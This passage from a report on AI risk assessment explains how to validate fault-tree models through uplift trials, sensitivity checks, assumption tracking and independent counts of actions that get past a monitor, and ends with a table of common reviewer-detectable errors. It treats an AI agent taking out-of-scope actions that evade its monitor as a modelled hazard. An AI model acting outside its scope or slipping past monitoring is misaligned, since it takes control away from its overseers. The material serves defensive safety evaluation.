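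An AI company could run STPA first and use the findings to draw better trees. It would still need the trees to estimate how often each scenario occurs, and some STPA findings, such as a monitor using a wrong description of the agent's scope, would be very hard to quantify.

### Validating AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues report that validation is among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no outcomes against which to check a model of AI catastrophe, and developers document near misses poorly. Waiting for a catastrophe to provide the data would defeat the purpose of the models.

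Even past cyberattacks are a weak test of an assessment, because sources disagree widely about the damage they caused. Jackson and colleagues also expect that finding out what attackers can do without AI will get harder as more attackers use AI in ways outsiders can't see. Researchers may then have to run experiments in which only some of the participants are given AI.

Such an experiment, called an uplift trial, can test one part of a model. Suppose a model predicts that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack from 10 to 20 percent. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The modellers should record their prediction before they see the result, then use the result to update the model. The trial would not test how many novices attempt attacks, or how quickly defenders respond.

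Sensitivity checks need no new data. Modellers vary one input at a time across its plausible range and see whether the conclusion changes. They can also check whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. If a safeguard looks best with one expert's figures and worst with another's, the ranking is unreliable. A stable ranking could still be wrong, since every version of the assessment may omit the same cause.

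Jackson and colleagues consider it more practical to track assumptions. For each input, the modellers record the assumption behind it, the evidence and their confidence. The company might record that its response team has 4.6 hours, based on tests of the current agent, and that a faster agent would invalidate that figure. The workshop's participants generally thought such changes should trigger an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough.

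The company can also check the common events in its tree. The tree predicts that two actions a year will get past the monitor. If staff found seven in one year, using logs that don't depend on the monitor, the chance of seven or more would be about 0.5 percent if the tree were right. The company should then revise the frequency of out-of-scope actions or the monitor's miss rate. Finding two would support that part of the tree but give almost no evidence about the response team, which faces a real case only once in ten years.

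A reviewer can find many errors before any outcomes exist, by reading the report and asking for specific evidence:

| Common error | How it shows in the report | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Vague severe outcome | "Major harm" with no threshold or time limit | A definition that two people apply to ten cases with the same results |
| Misleading unit | A low rate per run, with no yearly total | The number of runs, and how many could have caused serious harm |
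| Missing term for unlisted causes | The total is exactly the sum of the listed scenarios | An estimate for "other", based on incidents that matched nothing on the list |
| Multiplied probabilities without a dependence argument | Several moderate failure rates produce a tiny result | Tests of each safeguard on the cases earlier ones missed |
| Recovery without a surviving cue | The response starts with an alert from the safeguard that failed | A drill without that alert, or no credit for the recovery |
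| Mitigation counted twice | Past losses already reflect backups, and a later branch credits the backups again | The source of the loss figures, and a calculation that credits the backups once |
| Old failure data for a new model | The tests are older than the model's release | New tests, or a stated discount on the old results |
| No observed failures treated as no risk | A failure probability of zero, or far below 3/*n* | The number of independent tests and an upper bound |
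| Fixed probabilities for an agent that adapts | Blocking one path leaves the others unchanged | Tests with that path closed |
| One figure compared with a limit | No range, and no mention of whether the figure is a mean or a median | The mean, a 90 percent range and the assumptions that would push the result over the limit |
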